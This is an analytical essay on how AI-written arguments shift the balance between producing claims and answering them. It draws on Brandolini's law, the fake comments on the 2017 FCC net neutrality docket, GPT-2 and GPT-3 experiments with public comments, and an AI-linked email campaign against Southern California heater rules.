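# When one side of a debate writes with AI: the cost of making arguments and the cost of answering them

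## What it costs to make an argument and what it costs to answer it

The production cost of a public argument is the time and money needed to make it and submit it somewhere it might count, such as a government office, a scientific journal or a court. The answering cost is the time and money needed to read it, check it and reply. For a long time people did all this work themselves, and a campaigner who wanted a hundred different letters had to write them or find a hundred people who would.

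Large language models, the AI systems that write text on request, have removed most of the cost of producing arguments. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) estimated that an operation publishing ten articles a day would cost roughly $4,500 a month without AI (about $15 per article) and 30 cents a month with Google's Gemini model (about a tenth of a cent per article). Answering arguments also takes less work than it used to, but the reduction is much smaller because people still do much of the reading and checking. Whether this gap affects a decision depends on who has to answer, how much time they have, and what happens to the claims they don't get to.

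### Brandolini's law and the Gish gallop

In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while showing what it left out took a long, dry dissertation. The version people now quote comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who wrote on Twitter in January 2013 that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show.

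Brandolini's law is an adage, and its factor of ten is a figure of speech rather than a measurement. The newsletter writer Itamar, in *Brandolini's Law*, calls the law "a general observation, rather than an empirical fact" and offers a weaker version that holds more often, which is that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create.

In some anecdotes, answering a bad argument takes more work than making it, and in others it takes less. During the COVID-19 pandemic Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a YouTube video that, by Yates's estimate, had taken its maker, a pineapple importer, 15 minutes. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *bullshit asymmetry principle*, asked when the law is true and when it isn't. A reader who signed as Kaiser replied that it is false, giving the example of mathematicians, who need very little time to reject an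 obviously wrong proof of a famous problem. Kaiser's other example was Brian Wansink, a researcher on eating habits whose papers contained many elementary statistical errors. Gelman agreed that critics had discredited Wansink's decades of work with less effort than Wansink had put into it. Another reader objected that the effort of answering Wansink should also include persuading people to stop believing his conclusions.

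Part of the disagreement is about what counts as refuting, because showing a mistake is often quick but changing the minds of people who believed it is slow. Another reader argued that most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody bothers to refute it, and the cases people remember when they quote the law are the stubborn ones. That seems right, and it makes ten to one a poor guess for the average bad argument.

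The closest thing to a measurement comes from a study that used AI for both writing and checking. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for 5,880 false or misleading news articles and had an AI agent with web search check the results. An article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check on average, a ratio of about 12. The ratio varied widely between models, which weakens the apparent support for Brandolini. It was 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive writer, and 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, the cheapest. Checking costs for those two differed far less, at about 15 and 22 cents, so the ratio mostly reflects the price of the writing model. It also leaves out the cost of writing a reply and any time people spend.

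In a timed debate, a speaker can deliberately make more claims than the opponent has time to answer. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, named this tactic the Gish gallop after Duane Gish, a creationist who travelled the United States debating defenders of evolution. The creationist usually spoke for 45 minutes or an hour while the opponent listened. One of Scott's examples is the remark that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The remark takes one sentence, but the opponent has to explain that Gould was talking about the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and then that a famous name doesn't settle a scientific question. In Scott's experience, opponents who answered a handful of such claims still lost, because the audience went home thinking "Yeah, but" about a claim the opponent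 had not reached.

A debater can use the Gish gallop without lying, for example by making thirty true but misleading points. Scott later defined the tactic as a flood of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available, according to a 2023 newspaper column reported by the National Center for Science Education (NCSE). Her remedy was to debate one agreed topic at a time, with ten minutes for the speaker, five for the rebuttal and two for a last word. Gish's organisation, the Institute for Creation Research, refused those terms whenever anyone proposed them. The tactic caused much less trouble on radio, where Scott could interrupt and ask what a claim implied.

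### How many arguments go unanswered

Some arithmetic makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose *n* arguments arrive each week. Each takes *a* hours to answer, counting the reading, the checking and the reply, and the people who answer have *K* hours between them. They can deal with *K/a* arguments a week. If more than that arrive, the share that goes unanswered is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{K}{n \cdot a}\right)$$

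Suppose one side uses AI to produce 30 claims in a few minutes. Answering each claim takes 20 minutes of reading and checking and 10 minutes of writing, so *a* is half an hour and answering all 30 takes 15 hours. If the other side has only 10 hours, it can answer 20 claims and must leave a third unanswered. If it also uses AI to draft its replies, and drafting takes no human time, each claim needs only the 20 minutes of reading and checking. It can then answer all 30 in exactly 10 hours.

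That restores the balance only while *n* stays put, and for a side that writes with AI, *n* is the easiest number to change.

| Claims per week | Hours needed if people write the replies | Share unanswered | Hours needed if AI drafts the replies | Share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0% | 6.7 | 0% |
| 30 | 15 | 33% | 10 | 0% |
| 60 | 30 | 67% | 20 | 50% |
| 300 | 150 | 93% | 100 | 90% |

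Free drafting raises the weekly capacity from 20 claims to 30. The gain is ten claims whether 30 arrive or 300, and the other side can cancel it with a few more minutes of machine time. To answer more, the answering side has to shorten the 20 minutes of reading and checking by letting a machine do some of it and trusting the results. Unanswered claims can also accumulate. At the original capacity of 20 a week, twelve weeks of 30 claims each leave a backlog of 120, which would take six weeks to clear if nothing new came in.

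The formula assumes that every argument is new, but many repeat each other, so people can group them and answer each group once. Let *d* be the number of distinct arguments and *g* the hours it takes to put one submission in its group. The work becomes *n·g + d·a*. If 300 submissions contain 10 distinct arguments and sorting takes a minute each, the sorting takes 5 hours and the answering another 5. Without grouping, those 10 hours of work would leave 93% of the submissions unanswered. Identical form letters are easy to sort. AI can make sorting harder by wording each copy differently. If each submission then takes five minutes to sort, the sorting alone takes 25 hours. Software that groups texts by meaning lowers *g* again, so submissions that vary only in wording are easier to handle than ones that vary in substance.

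Recent work on science describes the same condition. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), a research community can keep filtering papers only while the number that arrive, times the cost of checking each one, stays within its collective capacity (*n·a* ≤ *K* in the symbols above). *NOVA* (2026) derives a similar limit for an AI system that generates candidate discoveries and checks every one of them from a single budget *B*. If each candidate costs *c* to generate and *τ* to check on average, the system can process *B/(c + τ)* candidates, which is close to *B/τ* when *τ* is much larger than *c*. At the average prices from VEX-Bench, free generation would let the system process only 8% more candidates.

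But when one budget covers both generating and checking, whoever runs the system pays for the checking and so has a reason to stop generating. Public argument lacks this restraint, because a campaigner who sends 300 claims to a public office pays for none of the hours the office spends on them. The software researcher Martin Monperrus's rule for such arrangements is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker".

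People with too much to check rarely skip exactly a third of it and may instead skim all of it, which lowers *a* by making the check worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts the equivalent for firms that use AI agents. As the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of having a human check the result, firms short of checkers deploy the agents unchecked, and hidden risks accumulate.

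### Three ways volume can work

Suppose one person uses AI to send an office 300 letters that contain 10 distinct arguments. Argument volume, the number of separate submissions or claims one side puts forward, is 300 if we count letters and 10 if we count distinct arguments, and the number of people behind it is one. Which figure matters depends on how the volume affects the people who receive it.

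Letters can act as a count of supporters. An official who sees 10,000 letters against a plan may conclude that 10,000 people oppose it, and copies of one sentence work as well as essays for this purpose. The official needs to know whether a real person endorses each letter and how much that person cares. A letter that took one click is weaker evidence of caring than one that took an evening to write, even if the sender is real and agrees with every word.

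Volume can also matter because each distinct argument needs an answer, however many people make it. One person with 40 sound objections rightly creates more work than 10,000 people who share a single objection. AI may do some good here, since it helps people without lawyers or research staff find and phrase objections that nobody would otherwise have made.

Finally, a large volume of letters can burden readers, whatever the letters say. Even letters that represent nobody and persuade nobody use up *K*, leaving fewer hours for everyone else who wrote that week.

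A remedy for one of these effects may not help with another. Checking identities makes the count of objectors more reliable, but a verified citizen can still send 40 objections. Grouping duplicates reduces the workload but doesn't make the count more reliable.

### When cheap production matters

A newspaper editor who receives 300 letters can print three and bin the rest, so making letters easier to write barely affects the editor. Some other readers must, by law or under their own rules, answer every submission they receive, and each one takes hours.

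In other settings nobody has to answer an argument, but silence counts as conceding it. The purest example is competitive debating in American schools. Judges often award a round to one team because the other failed to answer an argument, and debaters exploit this by "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading"), talking as fast as possible to fit more arguments in. Scott's audiences applied the same rule informally. Experiments can test how far a longer list of claims actually persuades people.

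The ease of producing arguments also matters when readers cannot quickly discard bad ones. If a one-minute look were enough to reject four in five of the 60 claims in the table, screening would take an hour and answering the remaining 12 would take 6. The team would finish with 3 hours to spare instead of leaving two-thirds of the claims unanswered. That saving depends on being able to reject bad claims so quickly. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* argues that peer review, citation and journal prestige all worked as filters on the unstated condition that papers took a lot of work to produce. Readers elsewhere have relied on similar cues, such as clean prose, orderly structure and a list of references. AI gives all of these to good and bad arguments alike, so readers have to examine the substance before rejecting anything.

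### The objection that one error is enough

Some critics think Brandolini had the asymmetry backwards. The glossary entry *Brandolini's Law* sets out the case that Elliot Temple makes under the name Critical Fallibilism. On this view, criticism is easier than creation because a proposal needs a goal, a solution and reasoning that connects them, and a critic can refute the whole by refuting any one part. The critic doesn't have to answer thirty supporting points with thirty rebuttals, because arguments aren't decided by adding up scores. Answering a bare assertion doesn't even require research, since asking for a source is a complete reply and takes less effort than making up the lie.

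This is right about arguments that form a chain. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, each with a one in ten chance of being wrong. A checker who stops at the first error reads fewer than 10 steps on average and, at 20 minutes a step, finishes in a little over three hours. Suppose instead that the 30 items are separate reasons to oppose a regulation, each able to stand by itself. Refuting one leaves the other 29 in place, so the checker has to go through all of them, which takes 10 hours however many are wrong. A Gish gallop is a list of this kind, which is why a biologist could refute several items and still fail to win over the audience.

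Finding the decisive error can also be hard. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) starts from the premise that falsifying a solution can be harder than generating one. It introduces REFUTE, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find counterexamples to subtly incorrect solutions of algorithmic problems. The hard part is finding an input on which the program fails. Once someone has found one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the program.

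The "Source?" reply has lost more of its effectiveness than the others. In 2013, a person who had made something up had to do some work to find a source for it. A language model can now produce a citation in seconds, real or invented, and the critic then has to look it up and read it. The glossary entry concedes that lying about fabricated sources can create substantial research work, and treats this as an exception to ordinary low-effort nonsense, but it is much less of an exception when one side writes with AI.

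The objection is still useful because the cost of an answer depends on the standard it has to meet. Gelman distinguishes between showing that a claim is false and showing that the evidence for it is weak. It would be hard, perhaps impossible, to prove that beautiful parents are no more likely than others to have daughters, but it is much easier to show that the evidence offered for the claim that they are is weak. An office that may simply reply "not shown" therefore has a far smaller *a* than one that has to establish the truth.

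### Answers that are easy to check

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku. Filling in the grid takes many attempts, but checking a completed one is trivial. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Others take more work to check, and for these Wei cites Brandolini's law and the fact-checking of essays. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

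Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that a good set of tests spares a programmer from reading code line by line. The author of an argument can also make it easier to check by showing the working. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but if someone supplies them, confirming the answer takes a split second. A mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line is the extreme case. Most of what people argue about in public is closer to the diet example than to the primes. No quick calculation can confirm a forecast of what a rule will do to small firms, or a claim about what a company intended.

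### Falling prices and fixed hours

Using AI to make arguments and to answer them is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. In the full study, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in real use, but even a much slower fall would matter for debates.

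Web-search fees made up 11.46 of the 17.86 cents it cost to check an article in VEX-Bench. If those fees stayed the same and a year of the same price decline divided all other costs by 13, writing an article would cost about a tenth of a cent and checking it about 12 cents. The ratio between them would rise from 12 to more than 100 even though both sides would pay less, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a heavier burden.

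Human hours don't follow that curve. At 17.86 cents each, a machine can check 1,000 articles for $179, while a person who spends half an hour on each needs 500 hours. Cheaper computing reduces those hours only if the person hands over part of the job. AI can take over the drafting and much of the sorting. But where a person still has to read a claim and take responsibility for the answer, *K* is a number of human hours, and an office that needs more hours has to hire more people.

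## Mass comments before language models and the 2017 net neutrality docket

US federal agencies are among the readers who can't discard arguments just because there are too many. Before finalising most regulations, an agency has to invite public comments and address their contents. Campaigners were sending agencies millions of comments years before language models could write them, so rulemaking is a good place to study the effects of volume alone.

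### What an agency has to do with a comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment, usually through the website regulations.gov. The agency then issues a final rule with its response to the comments. It must consider all relevant matters that commenters raise but need not change the rule in response to each one, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments" (Max Weiss, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, 2019).

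An agency does not have to count comments as votes, and 100,000 people who write only that they hate a proposal have raised at most one point. Tax officials told GAO that their legal obligations are the same no matter how many comments arrive.

An agency that leaves a significant point unanswered risks a court challenge from opponents of the rule. Some taxpayers have argued that judges should overturn tax regulations because the agency did not adequately respond to public comments. Because of this, the officials said, they now add explanations to their final rules. An agency may disregard comments that are plainly irrelevant, nonsensical, duplicate or signed with a fake name, but someone has to look at them first.

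### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps, or charging companies more to reach consumers at faster speeds. The docket, the public file on the proposal, received more than 22 million comments, a record. New York Attorney General Letitia James reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the Associated Press article *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021).

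More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal. The industry group Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 49 cents a comment. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" by making repeal look like a popular cause. This was astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people.

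The money went to marketing companies known as lead generators, which collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to find people who agreed to have a comment sent in their name. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* follows one chain of contracts, in which the industry group hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small Californian advertising firm. The firm reported that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part, but none of them had agreed to anything. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online in 2016, and took most of the rest from records it had supplied a year earlier for comments in a different FCC proceeding.

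The Attorney General's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. It found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. Three of the lead generators, responsible for some 5.4 million comments, agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million, and three others settled for $615,000 in 2023, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The settlements total a little more than the campaign's budget, but they came years after the FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017.

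Working alone, a 19-year-old in California who supported net neutrality used an automated script to send more than 7.7 million comments, about 90% as many as the industry had bought for $4.2 million. Another 1.6 million comments for net neutrality came from a source that investigators did not identify, and many gave postal addresses outside the United States. In total, about 9.3 million fake comments supported the existing rules and 8.5 million opposed them.

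The two operations had very different costs. The student's script shows that sending a comment was already nearly free in 2017. The industry group was paying for the agreement of real people, which was harder to get. Its contractors charged the price of real agreement but supplied false attribution (using a real person's name without consent).

### How analysts sorted the copies

Nobody could have read all 22 million comments closely, but this wasn't necessary because most were duplicates. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) reports that only about 6% of the comments were unique, and that the rest arrived more than once, in some cases hundreds of thousands of times. Seven texts made up 38% of the docket. Submission records show that on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. A consulting firm found that about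 a third of all the comments came from temporary or disposable email domains.

Some senders had tried to disguise the copying by swapping synonyms. Weiss shows how this worked in a campaign of 1.3 million comments that the analyst Jeff Kao examined. Each sentence had a fixed series of slots, and software filled each slot from a short list of equivalent phrases. One comment might open with "I strongly" and the next with "I want to". A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. These look different to someone skimming the docket, but an analyst who has found the template can group all 1.3 million comments together.

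After setting such comments aside, analysts had roughly 800,000 that were probably unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99% of those opposed repeal. The FCC repealed the rules anyway, so the majority of commissioners did not base their decision on a count of the comments most likely to have come from individuals.

Grouping comments by text shows which are copies, but not who sent them. In 2019, Weiss described the great majority of the copied comments as part of campaigns for repeal. The Attorney General's office, which had obtained internal documents, later found that slightly more than half of the fake comments opposed repeal. A copied comment isn't necessarily fake, because members of an environmental group who sign its form letter may sincerely agree with it.

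Brookings' *More than spam?* explains how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) handles ordinary campaigns of this kind. The agency runs comments through plagiarism-detection software, posts one copy from each group of identical comments and records how many were submitted, so officials don't have to read the same letter thousands of times. When EPA proposed a rule in 2014 on which waters federal law protects, it received more than a million comments, and about 90% were identical texts from organised campaigns.

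*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded that mass and fake comments were not a crisis for the regulatory system, and found no evidence that they had widely harmed the substance of rules. That judgement was reasonable at the time, as it drew on interviews with officials in 2020, when most mass comments were still copies.

### Whether mass campaigns change rules

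EPA's labels also make campaigns easy to study. The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues compared 720 mass comment campaigns, in which organisations get many people to send the same message, with 417 comments that companies and other organisations wrote for themselves. The campaigns and comments responded to 21 rules that EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. A member of the team summarised the early results in *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019).

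In its published responses, EPA acknowledged 81% of the mass comment campaigns and 79% of the organisations' own comments. But it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times on average and to a campaign's only three times. The average campaign had more than 10,000 submissions, but its text averaged only 223 words, mostly statements of support or opposition. By contrast, one consumer group's comment on a power plant rule contained 16 pages of data and recommendations.

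The researchers then compared what commenters had asked for with what EPA changed, on five dimensions including the substances a rule covers and its compliance dates. The changes matched organisations' requests 42% of the time and campaigns' requests 26% of the time. When the researchers extended the sample to 1,049 campaigns and 22 rules, they found that EPA cited campaigns at lower rates than other comments, although the rates of acknowledgement had been nearly equal in the smaller sample. The final rules still generally failed to match what commenters wanted, especially what campaigns wanted.

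The gap between 42% and 26% doesn't prove that EPA favours organisations, because the two groups wanted different things. Campaigns by advocacy groups mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, and a deadline is probably easier to move than a pollution limit. The influence of many campaigns is also hard to see because they want the agency to change nothing. In the Brookings data on EPA proposals from 2007 to 2014, 57% of campaigns urged the agency to finalise the rule as it stood.

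Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split proposed EPA rules into obligations, which are single requirements such as a deadline, a threshold or a duty to report. They used a language model to extract the obligations and match comments to them, and checked samples of its work without seeing its answers. They then compared each proposed obligation with the final rule. The study analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings, from a collection of 786,197 comments sent between 2010 and 2022, and 29 of the rulemakings yielded usable obligations.

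EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the association was smaller and could have been due to chance. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The overall gap may arise because rules that attract many comments also tend to change a lot.

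The direction of the comments made no clear difference. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter. Some obligations had both, which blurs the comparison, but if officials were counting votes, opposition should have led to changes more often than support.

About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation belonged to clusters of near-identical letters. If the number of copies had influenced the revisions, counting each cluster once should have weakened the link between comments and revisions, but it didn't. The study is descriptive and cannot show what caused any revision. Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the proposed obligations, and most of EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

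A large comment count can help officials defend a decision they already favour. Broadband for America was paying for this effect, which neither study would detect. Brookings cites an EPA official who told a hostile House committee in 2011 that more than 800,000 comments supported the agency's clean air rules. About two-thirds of them had come from organised campaigns. The comments may have been useful to the agency even if they didn't change the rules.

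### Two early tests of machine-written messages

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a federal comment website would accept machine-written text in bulk. The site was taking comments on Idaho's application to require work reporting from some recipients of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones and trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on them. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit those over four days.

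Weiss's machine-written comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments Idaho's proposal received. The website blocked his computer after 897 submissions, and the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. The exercise cost less than $100, or under 10 cents a comment. As soon as the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency what had happened and withdrew every machine-written comment, so the experiment can't show what effect they would have had on the decision.

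Weiss also asked paid online workers to distinguish the machine-written comments from real ones. The 108 who had passed a short test with obvious examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They mostly guessed "human", and recognised only 31% of the machine-written comments. Some took typing errors and a leftover instruction to "[Insert Comment Here]" in the real comments as signs of a machine. Weiss had discarded about half the machine's drafts, which made the rest harder to detect than a flood of unedited text would have been. The readers also spent only 13.5 seconds on each comment, though officials with thousands to read might not spend much longer.

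The 1,001 comments repeated a much smaller number of arguments. Weiss sorted the main ones under six headings, including lost coverage, extra paperwork and the cost to the state. Some resembled legal arguments that had already persuaded courts to block work requirements elsewhere. An official who recognised the repeated arguments could have answered each of them once. The invented personal histories would have been harder to deal with. In one comment, the supposed writer had been a social worker in Idaho for 35 years, and an official could not have told from the text that no such person had written it.

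In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe a 2020 experiment in which they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, who didn't know they were being studied. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six subjects, and GPT-3 wrote others modelled on them. The researchers then compared how often legislators replied to each kind.

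Legislators answered the machine's emails only about two percentage points less often than the students'. Response rates were nearly the same on gun control and health. On education, the rate was slightly higher for the machine's emails, though that difference could have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, it was about four points lower. A few emails were recognizably machine-written, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who was a single father.

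A reply shows that an office judged the email worth answering, but not that the legislator changed position or even read it. State legislators are free to ignore letters, though, so their replies are a fair test of whether their offices could recognize and ignore machine-written emails. For the most part they couldn't, and they spent time answering fictitious constituents.

### What varied text changes

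In August 2023 the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed a rule on reporting digital asset transactions, such as cryptocurrency sales. The docket holds 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI to write theirs, and others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own concerns. IRS officials told GAO that AI had increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them, because AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. GAO concluded that this makes duplicates harder to identify.

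A proposed rule on tax credits for clean hydrogen, published four months later, drew 29,989 comments, and interest groups had given their members templates to work from. Once officials recognise a template, they can look for it in other comments. With AI-written comments, they may have to work out what each one argues before they can group it. Sorting 44,821 comments takes about 750 hours at the one minute per comment assumed earlier, and more than 3,700 hours at five minutes, which is nearly two years' work for one full-time employee. Both times per comment are illustrative, since GAO gives no figures for staff time.

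The IRS has software that finds near-duplicates, which it bought for litigation. The software helped with the digital asset comments, but officials had used it for only about five proposed regulations. They sometimes found it slower than sorting by hand, because someone has to upload the comments and set up accounts. As of early 2026, the agency had no way to tell which comments AI had helped to write, and no AI tools for analysing comments.

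Even with a perfect detector, officials would still have to decide how to treat AI-written comments. IRS officials said they must consider unique comments whether or not AI wrote them, and someone who uses a chatbot to explain a real objection is doing what the law invites people to do. But AI can vary the wording of comments, and officials used to rely on copied text to see which comments belonged together. Copied text also alerted investigators to fraud in 2017. Kreps and Kriner think the manipulation of the net neutrality docket was easy to detect only because the technology was so crude. Even with varied wording, 75,000 comments in one second would look suspicious, but a sender can spread them out, as Weiss did by making the program wait for random intervals.

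Individually worded comments would also have added little to the 2017 campaigners' $4.2 million budget. At about a tenth of a cent each, the price per article in the 2024 study of election disinformation, 8.5 million comments would have cost roughly $8,500. Obtaining the names honestly would still have been the expensive part.

The digital asset comments did not overwhelm the IRS. Treasury and IRS officials told GAO that they had enough staff "at the time", and said the volume had not substantially changed their timetable for either rule. They issued final regulations on digital assets in July and December 2024 and on hydrogen in January 2025.

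## Two campaigns against proposed rules, in Southern California and Britain

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its professional staff draft the rules, but the board that votes on them consists largely of local politicians, who are more likely than tax officials to treat mass emails as a count of voters instead of looking for points they have to answer. In June 2025 the board rejected two rules on gas heaters after more than 20,000 emails opposed them. The firm behind the emails advertises AI tools for writing such messages, and at least three of the supposed senders say they knew nothing about the emails.

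Britain's health department received many more suspect responses in 2023, during a consultation on smoking and vaping. It identified about 91,000 of them as automated and removed them, and the policy they opposed went ahead.

### The rules on gas heaters

The South Coast rules covered furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027, 50% from 2029 and 90% by 2036, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater they sold, and five times as much for each one beyond the number the targets allowed. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma. Nobody would have had to replace a working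 heater, and shops could have kept selling gas models.

An earlier draft was much stricter. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) reports that the October 2024 version would have required all newly installed furnaces and water heaters to be zero-emission, starting with new buildings in 2026. SoCalGas, the country's largest gas utility, and the business group BizFed then asked mayors and councillors to object. A BizFed consultant drafted a letter, and several local governments copied it almost word for word onto their own letterhead. The board postponed its vote from December to June, and the staff replaced the requirement with sales targets. The switch to targets lowered the expected reduction in nitrogen oxides from 10 tons a day to 6.

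### Twenty thousand emails

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, ran the email campaign. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. Klink did not answer questions from the Los Angeles Times about who paid for the campaign or what it cost, so nobody can compare its cost with the 49 cents a comment that the broadband industry paid in 2017.

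Klink hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink and CiviClick described the campaign in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that it had contacted more than half a million people from its database and generated more than 20,000 messages, roughly one for every 25 people. When the district amended the rules, its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version, so CiviClick ran a second round. Klink said that this round produced three times as many emails as the first, which suggests about 5,000 in the first round and 15,000 in the second.

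According to Klink, the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide". But the article was an advertisement, and both men had a commercial interest in making the campaign look decisive. They were also careless with details. Klink said one of the rules covered air conditioners, but it covered water heaters. Clevinger said they had "won by one vote", but the vote was 7–5, and two of the seven would have had to switch to give the rules a majority.

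### What the district could find out

The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reported in Canary Media (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*) that several messages carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick email address.

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named as senders and asked whether they had written or authorised the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a letter and three had no knowledge of one. The district said five replies were too few to reach a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

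It was right to be cautious about three denials out of five replies. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false names would run from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because someone who discovers a forged letter in their name may be keener to answer than someone who clicked a button months ago and forgot about it. If we assume nothing about the 167 people who didn't reply, the number of letters sent without the person's knowledge could be anywhere from 3 to 170 out of 172.

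A better estimate would have taken much more work. The district would have needed about 96 replies to estimate the share of false names to within ten percentage points. At its response rate of 3%, that meant contacting some 3,300 people, and those who replied might still have differed from those who didn't. If each enquiry took a staff member five minutes (an illustrative figure), contacting all 20,000 would have taken nearly 1,700 hours and produced fewer than 600 replies.

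The emails' technical data offered no easier way to tell whether the named senders had agreed to them. Advocacy platforms routinely send messages on behalf of people who have consented, so an honest campaign would also produce thousands of emails from one company's servers. The district told Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that paid campaigns which automate submissions for individuals "can be difficult to verify". If records of consent exist, CiviClick is the most likely to hold them. Companies' internal documents helped New York's Attorney General trace the false comments of 2017, but an air district would struggle to obtain such documents by emailing residents.

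Environmental groups have therefore asked prosecutors to investigate. According to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to open an investigation. No investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared in spring 2026, and a few months later Planning Magazine mentioned only the calls for one.

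### Whether AI wrote the emails

The Los Angeles Times broke the story in February 2026. Government Technology reprinted the article under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but nobody has established that AI generated the comments or that they swayed the decision. According to the article itself, it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media that CiviClick used no AI to generate messages in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages.

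There are reasons to doubt the denial. Futurism found that CiviClick advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" messages. In the sponsored article, Clevinger boasted that his company had sent personalised messages, while most platforms push standard form letters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" and that the denial made an investigation more important.

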